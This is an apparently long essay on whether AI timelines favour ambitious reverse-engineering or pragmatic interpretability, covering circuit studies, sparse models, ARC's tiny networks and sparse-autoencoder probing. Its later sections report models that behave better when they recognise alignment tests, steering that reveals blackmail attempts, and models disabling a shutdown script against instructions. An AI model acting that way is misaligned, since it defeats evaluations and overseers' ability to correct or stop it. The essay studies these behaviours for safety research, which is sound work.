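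Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world by Mia's estimate, and 54% more by Will's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could reduce it there by more than 1.29 points by Mia's estimate, or 1.54 by Will's.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. It is less convinced that funders do, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. So despite its title, the note gives a skilled interpretability researcher some reason to favour short timelines. That reason is weaker for a student who needs two years of training, and it has weakened for everyone since January, when the 2027 scenario was almost two years away.

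The contributors say their estimates could easily have made the short-timeline future look best if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They care more about the conceptual point that a comparison of timelines has to include the value of what a researcher would be saving.

### Planning for several dates at once

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes more time than there would be if the crucial events happened in 2027. He also rejects plans that assume the events will happen then and have no fallback if they don't. Few projects could pass both tests, but a field can if some researchers work on projects that produce useful results within a year and others on projects that need ten.

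One argument for planning across a broad range of dates is that informed people have debated timelines for years without agreeing, and many of them have very wide distributions themselves. Researchers therefore have little basis for ruling out either early or late dates. Another is that some of the most valuable projects take a long time. Founding a research field, training students and doing foundational research all look poor over three years but can look excellent over ten.

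The chance of finishing too late may also reduce a project's value by less than people expect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, a five-year project keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. It can easily remain a researcher's best option, since the best option is often several times better than the next.

This argument depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 80%, the project keeps only 20% of its value, so its potential benefit would have to be five times that of a quick project to match it. After November, members of the AI Futures Project are probably closer to the second case than the first, unless they expect a deliberate slowdown.

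Others accept that the distribution is broad and still think most people should focus on short timelines. One proponent gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On this view, most of the expected impact comes from the near term, because early dates are fairly likely and work has more leverage if they prove right. The proponent also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

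Forethought partly agrees. Direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but postponing long-term work sometimes has drawbacks. For interpretability, the asymmetry is plausible for early arrival dates, since a half-built method for decomposing networks may be of little help three years from now. It is more doubtful for late dates, because Gao expects many cheap methods to break before then. The illustration assumes the full asymmetry, and the two options still come out almost equal in the 50/30/20 case.

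### Adding leverage to the illustration

To include leverage, a researcher can multiply each deadline's contribution by an extra weight. Suppose the three-year deadline gets double weight. In the 50/30/20 case, cheap work rises from 1 to

$$2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5$$

The bottom-up programme is still worth 0.96, because it contributes nothing at three years and so doubling that deadline's weight has no effect. If the two later deadlines get double weight instead, cheap work is again worth 1.5, but the programme's value doubles to 1.92.

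| Probabilities of 3, 8 and 15 years | Deadlines with double weight | Bottom-up programme | Cheap work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | None | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50/30/20 | 3 years | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 50/30/20 | 8 and 15 years | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| 20/30/50 | None | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 20/30/50 | 3 years | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| 20/30/50 | 8 and 15 years | 3.72 | 1.80 |

The weights no longer add up to 1, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

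Two researchers who both accept the 50/30/20 probabilities should therefore make opposite choices if one thinks short timelines have twice the leverage and the other thinks long ones do. A much smaller difference would be enough, since the bottom-up programme comes out ahead if the two later deadlines get only 9% more weight than the first. Mia's and Will's estimates of the value of the future, which is just one component of leverage, differ by more than that.

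When the forecast is less balanced, leverage has to be much stronger to change the answer. In the 20/30/50 case, a researcher would have to give the three-year deadline more than five times the weight of the others for cheap work to come out ahead. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, they would have to give the later deadlines more than six times the weight of the first for the bottom-up programme to come out ahead.

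## How far is reverse-engineering from working on frontier models?

All of these calculations assume that the bottom-up programme needs at least five more years. If it needed only two, even a researcher who expected a three-year deadline might reasonably choose it. Nobody can directly measure how much longer the programme needs, but researchers do have a record of which behaviours they have explained, in which models, and how well the explanations held up in tests.

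### The 2022 circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that Daniel Tan still considered the most interesting in any language model. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", which the model prefers to "John" more than 99% of the time.

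The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them and the circuit uses 26, which the researchers sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence, and another group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test this account, the researchers switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its activations with their average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed information about which name is repeated and kept the rest. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the full model's margin in favour of the right name.

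Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the model's MLPs, the blocks between attention layers that process each token separately, and left them running when they tested the circuit. The model could still do the task after they removed almost any single MLP, but not after they removed all the MLPs after the first. Some of the computation the task needs therefore happens in a part of the network that the circuit doesn't describe.

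The circuit also failed the hardest test the researchers set. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both about equally. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets of heads that would produce the largest difference between the two results, they found some with a difference of 3.09 points, compared with the full model's normal margin of 3.56.

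The account did lead to a successful prediction. Since the circuit works by detecting duplicates, repeating both names in a passage should cause errors, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of such passages. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, given enough effort.

### Training a model to be readable

Three years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, got much simpler circuits by changing the model. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely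 to spread a concept across many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used an automatic pruning method to find the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

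The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares circuits like this one with the 2022 circuit, whose heads have 64 channels each. His group needs about half a dozen channels and neurons for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, which suggests an improvement of several hundredfold. The sixteenfold figure is a better measure of what sparse training adds, because it holds the tasks and the pruning method constant. Gao's comparison is between different tasks in different models, and the 2022 researchers never tried to break the circuit's heads into smaller parts.

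The tests of faithfulness were also somewhat stricter than in 2022. Gao and colleagues fixed every component outside the circuit at its average over all the training data, so the rest of the network could no longer supply information common to a particular kind of sentence. The circuits still did their tasks. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed.

Understanding one circuit also let researchers predict a failure in a sparse model. The model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the model did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the problem in similar ways.

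The researchers spent roughly one researcher-day interpreting each circuit by hand, but they did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They also knew the task in advance each time. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and the researchers were optimistic that they could have found it without being told what to look for. The bracket circuit has 283 such connections, plus another 1,217 from components they left out of their description. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to search a model for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

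### Why sparse training doesn't reach frontier models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Engineering could reduce this gap somewhat, but modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never match dense ones. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say nobody will be able to use the method to fully interpret a frontier model, or to train an interpretable one from scratch.

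Their preliminary solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one experiment, they changed the channel for quotation-mark type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers.

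A bridged model could also cover a single narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything. The researchers think this could help to argue that a model is safe, even if it doesn't amount to reverse-engineering the model. This would bring the bottom-up programme quite close to the pragmatic one, since the work would start from a question that somebody needs answered.

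Work in 2026 has strengthened the case that sparse models are readable, but has done little to close the gap with dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had explanations of their own, which was not true of dense models.

### A score of zero

Even these circuits are far from a full explanation, according to Gao. He writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones.

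Causal scrubbing, one of the strict standards, has two requirements. If researchers say two values of a component mean the same thing, swapping one for the other must not harm the model's performance. If they say a component is irrelevant, replacing it with any value it takes on the training data must not harm performance either. The sparse circuits meet the first requirement only on some tasks. They passed a test that replaces irrelevant components with their averages, but in early experiments the second requirement was much harder to satisfy than that test.

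Gao doesn't find the zeros discouraging, because researchers can still measure progress by moving to stricter metrics step by step. He points out that AI capabilities advanced very quickly although nobody had a precise definition of AGI. He does see a problem with incentives, because a researcher who satisfies a stricter metric may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and so have little reason to write the paper. He thinks the field should reward rigour more.

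He would start with small models and work up to larger ones. He thinks that if researchers designed good metrics and steadily improved on them, they could build an interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2. He expects that studying it would teach them a lot about making GPT-2 interpretable, especially if the same patterns recur in models of different sizes. He also lists methods that might bring sparse connections to existing models without retraining them, including ways of decomposing the weights.

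This plan is reasonable, but it is hard to estimate from it when reverse-engineering will work on frontier models. Its next milestone is a model from 2018, and everything scores zero on the metric, which shows that the work is unfinished but not how fast it is progressing.

### Tracing circuits in production models

Anthropic's attribution graphs instead start with models that people use. Gao describes this as trading some rigour for methods that scale to frontier models. Even so, Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

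Gao and colleagues describe two technical limits. First, attribution graphs do not fully explain why an attention head attends to one token and not another, although later work has made some progress on this. Second, the general connections between features, which should hold for every prompt, are so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. An auditor therefore can't yet search a wiring diagram of the whole model for a suspicious mechanism, and instead needs a prompt that activates it.

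A more basic worry is that the transcoders, which stand in for parts of the model, may leave out or rearrange some of the real computation. The circuit would then partly reflect the researchers' choice of tool. Anthropic's interventions on the original model, such as replacing Texas with California, reduce this worry only for the steps they test.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Even a tiny network can be hard to explain completely. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

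ARC defines "fully understand" unusually precisely. An explanation has to predict the model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on sample inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC then adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts that the explanation relies on are. For example, having to check whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit. ARC considers the model fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model during training.

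The simplest example that ARC works through has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and has to say which position holds the smaller one (the task is to find the second-largest number in a sequence). ARC checked the signs and sizes of the weights, which cost 14 bits, and then compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input, which cost 4 more. In two other regions, the coefficients had to be equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, which cost another 22:

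$$14 + 4 + 22 = 40 \text{ bits}$$

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied. The analysis predicts an error rate of about one in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or roughly one in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. The researchers also learned from it how to write down weights that make no errors.

Checking every region this way soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. The 32-parameter model finds the second-largest of three numbers, and ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the model's weights to keep the explanation short.

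The 432-parameter model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC identified what several of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. The researchers used these findings to build their own network by hand, and it reached 99%. But it has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to it, so they had found a good way to do the task without learning how the trained model does it.

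Readers of *AlgZoo* worked on the problem in the comments. One found a formula that fitted the activations of four neurons almost perfectly, but only partly understood how the weights produced that behaviour and had not looked at ten other neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so there was no small circuit to isolate. Neither had explained the whole model, though the second reader made enough progress that another commenter thought an estimate of the model's accuracy might be close.

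Large language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC thinks fully understanding its small models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. That seems right for complete explanation. It is less clear that interpretability needs such understanding to be mature in the sense of giving trustworthy answers about frontier models, because a researcher might establish that a model is lying without being able to predict its accuracy from its weights. ARC also thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. If so, progress has been slow partly because of neglect, and more effort could speed it up.

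ARC hopes to replace this kind of manual analysis with an algorithm. As a step in that direction, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that, for wide networks with random weights, reasoning from the weights can estimate the expected output more efficiently than running the network on many examples. Trained networks, which are the only ones anyone needs to audit, remain a key challenge, probably because an algorithm would need to account for how training had shaped them.

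### Why larger models are harder

Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. These reasons help explain why methods that work on a small model may need more than extra computing power to work on a large one.

Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting many concepts share the same neurons, which is called **superposition**. It is especially hard to deal with when a model spreads one concept or computation across several layers, because a tool that examines each layer separately will find only fragments. Even in their sparse bracket-counting model, Gao and colleagues found two attention layers writing to the same channel, and they had to run a separate experiment to establish that the second layer was only amplifying the first. Reverse-engineering a frontier model would require a vast number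 of such checks.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to untangle superposition, but they reconstruct a model's activations with a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so some of that error is part of the model's real computation rather than random noise. Nobody can say in advance whether the missing part matters for safety.

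**Self-repair**, in which other parts of a model take over the job of a part that has been removed, makes removal experiments misleading. Researchers usually find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what changes. When Wang and colleagues removed all the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, they expected GPT-2 small to fail. Its margin for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Four of the eight strongest replacements closely resembled the originals, while others had been doing something different. A researcher who relied on this experiment alone would have concluded that the original heads hardly mattered.

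One commenter on Gao's post has become less optimistic that people can reach robust, if imperfect, answers about a model by reasoning from its parts. This is partly because of self-repair and partly because some heads push against the correct answer, which Wang and colleagues also found in GPT-2 small. The commenter argues that being sure of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it.

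The last obstacle has grown as models have taken on longer tasks. Most circuits explain how a network chooses one token, but an AI agent may write thousands of tokens, use tools, read the results and continue over many turns. Each token is chosen partly at random and becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The cause of a bad decision may lie far back in the transcript, and standard techniques for tracing influence through a network often fail when a random choice comes in between. Even if every step were explained, someone would still have to explain how the steps combine to produce the agent's behaviour.

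Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that these difficulties have a common pattern. In their view, a network has some legible structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also contribute to its performance. Interpretability has succeeded by focusing on the legible part and has made little progress on the rest. If they are right, extrapolating from past successes gives too early a date for full understanding, because researchers have been doing the easier part first. They say they cannot rule out that ambitious goals would work with more time and investment.

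### A poor record or a young field?

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott blame the field's lack of insight on a flawed assumption. Gao and colleagues similarly allow, at the end of their paper, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole ambitious programme.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers this kind of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), though he doesn't mention Hendrycks or Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He concedes that current approaches may not deliver the necessary insights, but sees that as a reason to look for better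 ones.

The comparison with biology is helpful up to a point. Interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which biologists can't do. But people designed only the training process, and the mechanisms it produces are as unplanned as those in a cell. Biologists also do a great deal of good without a complete account of any organism, so their example supports partial understanding more than the bottom-up programme.

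Potts has a stronger case against the claim that interpretability never leads to anything. In 2013, researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to build one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of language model. These successes are real, but they improved capabilities, and each came from understanding one aspect of a network.

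On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, for when behavioural tests start to fail. This division makes sense for someone who expects long AI timelines.

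He also lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks themselves. But the list includes only fields that later proved useful. Still, a short record is weak evidence of permanent failure. Researchers first found circuits in image models in 2017, and the 2022 circuit was, as far as its discoverers knew, the largest attempt until then to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. A field this young may speed up a lot as people and money arrive, but there are very few data points for forecasting that it will.

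### What this implies about the years remaining

There is good evidence for a modest form of the first premise, that the bottom-up programme is very unlikely to mature within two or three years at the present pace. The methods with the most rigorous results work on small models built for the purpose, while the methods that can be applied to production models succeed on a minority of prompts. Nobody has shown how to combine the strengths of the two.

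Beyond that, a particular number is much harder to justify. Amodei's 5–10 years is a forecast for his brain scan, which might not have to meet ARC's standard or pass causal scrubbing. Someone who trusts only a complete explanation should expect a longer wait. People therefore disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what has to be ready.

Moving the illustration's range of maturity dates changes the result substantially, even if the chance of ever succeeding stays at 30%. The middle row of the table uses the original range, and every row values cheap work at 1 unit.

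| Possible maturity dates | Programme's value at 50/30/20 | Programme's value at 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Research-years 3 to 12 | 1.29 | 2.10 |
| Research-years 5 to 14 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| Research-years 8 to 17 | 0.57 | 1.29 |

The evidence so far is not enough to say with any confidence which of these rows is right. This doesn't matter for a researcher with the longer 20/30/50 timelines, because the programme is ahead in every row. With the shorter timelines, a shift of two or three years determines whether it is ahead.

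Some of the evidence also bears more on whether the programme can succeed than on when. Better engineering and cheaper chips might bring success closer if the only problem with sparse models is that they are expensive. But if capable models can't be described simply, extra years won't help, and the 30% is too high. A circuit that passed causal scrubbing in an ordinary dense model, even a small one, would be a reason to raise that estimate. So would a full explanation of ARC's 432-parameter network, particularly if the same method then worked on the larger models in the collection without months of new analysis for each.

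## Why did some mechanistic researchers change course?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Its reasons matter for the timeline argument because the team had itself worked on the bottom-up programme and has explained fairly precisely how much its decision depends on when AGI arrives.

The team's leader, Neel Nanda, was still describing the older goal in July 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024), he told an audience that models learn algorithms people can understand, but training doesn't reward making them legible, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the algorithms.

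### A year on sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would provide an interpretable description of any activation, which would have made many other interpretability tasks easier. It tracked progress by measuring how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations using only a few features at a time.

The scores improved, and SAEs kept working on frontier models. But nobody knew what the scores meant, because perfect reconstruction was never likely and researchers couldn't say how much error an SAE could have and still be useful. Google DeepMind later wrote that in the six months after Anthropic published its SAE for a one-layer model, its own team learned little about whether the technique could do what they hoped.

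The team made faster progress once it asked what people could do with an SAE that they couldn't do with simpler tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda calls this a far more productive way to do research.

### The March 2025 experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on the team published the results of one such test. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a model, even when users disguised them with a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

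The researchers expected probes built on SAE features to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in thousands of activation entries, including accidental ones that disappear when the data changes. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter most.

The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. They made the task harder by adding four jailbreaks to harmful requests and putting alarming text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the text's words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

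On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and on held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

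To give SAEs a fair chance, the team trained its existing ones further on real conversations, because their original training had included none of the chat model's own replies. This closed only about half the gap. The team also fitted a linear probe to the activations as the SAE had rebuilt them. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training. The SAE was therefore losing information that a probe needed to recognise new kinds of harmful request.

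The implications for reverse-engineering are less clear. The model may not build "harmful intent" out of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed. Or it may do so, but these SAEs hadn't learned the right concepts. The first would be a fundamental problem, while better training might fix the second. Smith and colleagues could not tell which was right, and in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

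SAEs also helped the same project find a flaw in its data. When the researchers looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the strongest seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team cleaned up the data for both methods, so the probe that outperformed the SAE method also benefited from it somewhat. The researchers thought they could plausibly have found the problem another way, given more time.

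### One negative result among several

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it was not enough on its own to change their direction. Other projects had reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets and found that the SAE probes rarely did better. They could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data just as well without an SAE. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results misled the researchers until they looked harder for a strong baseline and the improvements disappeared.

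Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent. But other groups also reported failures at steering models and removing knowledge from them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, though Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It gave basic SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the team's doubts about the old way of measuring progress. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

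Nanda now thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, while probes and steering vectors are better for detecting or changing a concept researchers can already name. In their 2026 paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues use almost the same distinction to reconcile the positive and negative results.

The exercise that Amodei cited in 2025 is a good example of the first kind of task. Teams searched for a hidden goal that other researchers had put into a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a team with an SAE won, and that one of its members, in New York, had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. But the exercise also provided a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind says that some solutions were therefore little more than an elaborate text search, and it is very unsure whether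 they would work on a real hidden goal.

So these failures are stronger evidence against using SAEs to answer questions researchers already know to ask than against using them to discover things nobody knew to look for. Such discovery is one of the main reasons people give for the bottom-up programme.

### A medium big deal

Nanda explained his change of mind when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025. He used to think mechanistic interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

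His early optimism came partly from his own research. He had studied the weights of a small model and worked out how it did modular addition, the arithmetic people use to add hours on a clock. The algorithm was unexpectedly elegant, and he thought researchers might understand everything important in much larger models too. He told 80,000 Hours that it had been right to test how far this ambition could go, but that it had not gone very well. Models were too messy, and he could not see researchers understanding enough of one to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive. He didn't expect any other method to provide that guarantee either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you.

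In his introduction to the episode, Wiblin summarises the problem as technical and practical barriers too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. That is close to the timeline argument, but Nanda didn't mention a deadline when he explained what he had got wrong, and his explanation would apply equally well to someone who expected AGI in 2060. He also said he did not want people to conclude that the field should massively scale down its investment in mechanistic interpretability.

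### How the pragmatic approach works

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which a Google DeepMind team published in December 2025, recommends that researchers start with a specific way their work could help AGI go well. It says they should then choose a "North Star", which is a stepping-stone goal, and find a proxy task for it.

One of its examples is about finding out whether future models are aligned. Tests won't show this if models behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the North Star is to stop them from doing that. The proxy task is to try to suppress this difference in a current model that has it.

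A proxy task can easily mislead researchers. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss any model that lies strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without making progress towards the goal.

Some projects start from curiosity instead, and the team aims to limit these to two weeks of free exploration. The researchers then look for a task that could show whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. They may extend the limit, but the team advises against doing so more than once.

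The task can test whether researchers understand a model. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason at length. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

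For any task, the team suggests trying simple methods for a few days before developing anything more complicated. If those fail, the team is open to complex methods, including those that come from reverse-engineering.

The team also prefers goals that don't require a complete explanation. In a companion post, Google DeepMind imagines a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. To find out whether the model was scheming or confused, investigators would need evidence about that one incident. They would not need claims that cover all cases, which Jan Betley thinks safety may require.

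The approach conflicts most directly with Leo Gao's plan to begin with small models and work up to larger ones. Google DeepMind thinks models like GPT-2 small are so different from frontier models that researchers can easily study quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that projects on small models can be valuable, but wants a more convincing goal and proxy task before anyone starts such a project.

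### How much of this depends on timelines?

The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It is particularly interested in AGI arriving within two to five years, because it considers those scenarios the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since current models will more closely resemble the systems that matter. It accepts that people who are confident of very long timelines won't share some of its urgency.

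The team's case for short feedback loops doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, though, because they think most long-term progress consists of shorter steps that researchers can test. Someone who expected AGI in 20 years could accept this and still choose a 15-year goal, as long as they could check their progress along the way.

Feedback loops could even help the bottom-up programme. Suppose that regular tests on real tasks made reverse-engineering 25% faster. The programme in the illustration would then fit ten research-years into eight calendar years, and its value in the 50/30/20 case would rise from 0.96 to

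$$10 \times 0.3 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1) = 1.14$$

which is more than the 1 unit from cheap work. This is a reason to change how people do reverse-engineering, and doesn't show that they should stop.

The team's disappointment with the results is harder to separate from timelines. If SAEs failed because networks have no simple structure to find, more time wouldn't help, and the date of AGI would be irrelevant. But the team doesn't rule out success with more time, so its disappointment is partly with the speed of progress, which matters more if AGI is near.

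The team's remaining reason is that models have become much more interesting to study. Researchers had worried for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of this. By the end of that year, frontier models clearly showed the behaviour, along with hints of scheming and other once-hypothetical problems. Researchers had also become better at training models to have a known flaw, which let them check whether a method found it. These changes make work that needs few resources more valuable, whether AI timelines are short or long.

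Researchers may also have reason to wait. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make their chain of thought unreadable. The team considers this problem extremely important but doesn't know whether today's experimental versions resemble the ones that will matter. It therefore thinks researchers can do only limited useful work on them for now. Waiting for better examples is sensible if AGI is ten years away, but a two-year timeline makes it much riskier.

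The team would probably have changed course even if it had expected AGI to take longer, though perhaps less sharply. It seems less likely that it would have done so if SAEs had beaten simple probes in 2025. The team still cites timelines in its closing appeal to other interpretability researchers, which it bases on the state of current models and on AGI timelines being "plausibly relatively short".

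One commenter on the post argued instead that if short timelines leave too little time for the real work, researchers should try to secure more time and consider moving into policy and activism. The team says in its companion post that its work would also be valuable to people who want a pause, because rigorous evidence that a model was scheming would help others respond properly to a warning.

### Finding misbehaviour behind a score of zero

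The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before release. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. They took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although Google DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

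The vector itself could have caused the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure if it contained concepts related to misbehaviour as well as concepts related to tests. In that case, the model might never have misbehaved without the vector. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check.

Lindsey's team also found that some steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours Anthropic was testing for. Perhaps the model still recognised the tests without saying so, or perhaps the vectors that did produce blackmail changed something else. Google DeepMind considers the tests contrived, so the 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use.

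Even so, the steering result gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the original 0%, and getting that result took very little understanding of how the model worked.

### A model that resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's own example needed no access to a model's internals. In the experiment, a model solves a series of maths problems on a computer and learns that it will shut down before it can finish. It can also access the script that carries out the shutdown. Some models disabled the script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

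Nanda was worried that this might be real self-preservation. His team started by reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because more complicated methods were expensive to use on a model of that size. According to Wiblin's interview with him, the model reasoned that it had to solve all the problems and couldn't do so if it shut down. Sometimes it also considered whether the strange situation was a puzzle the user wanted it to solve.

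The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When they said that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, the model always complied. It also allowed the shutdown when they said they would then delete the model and replace it with a better one, which is hard to explain if it was trying to preserve itself.

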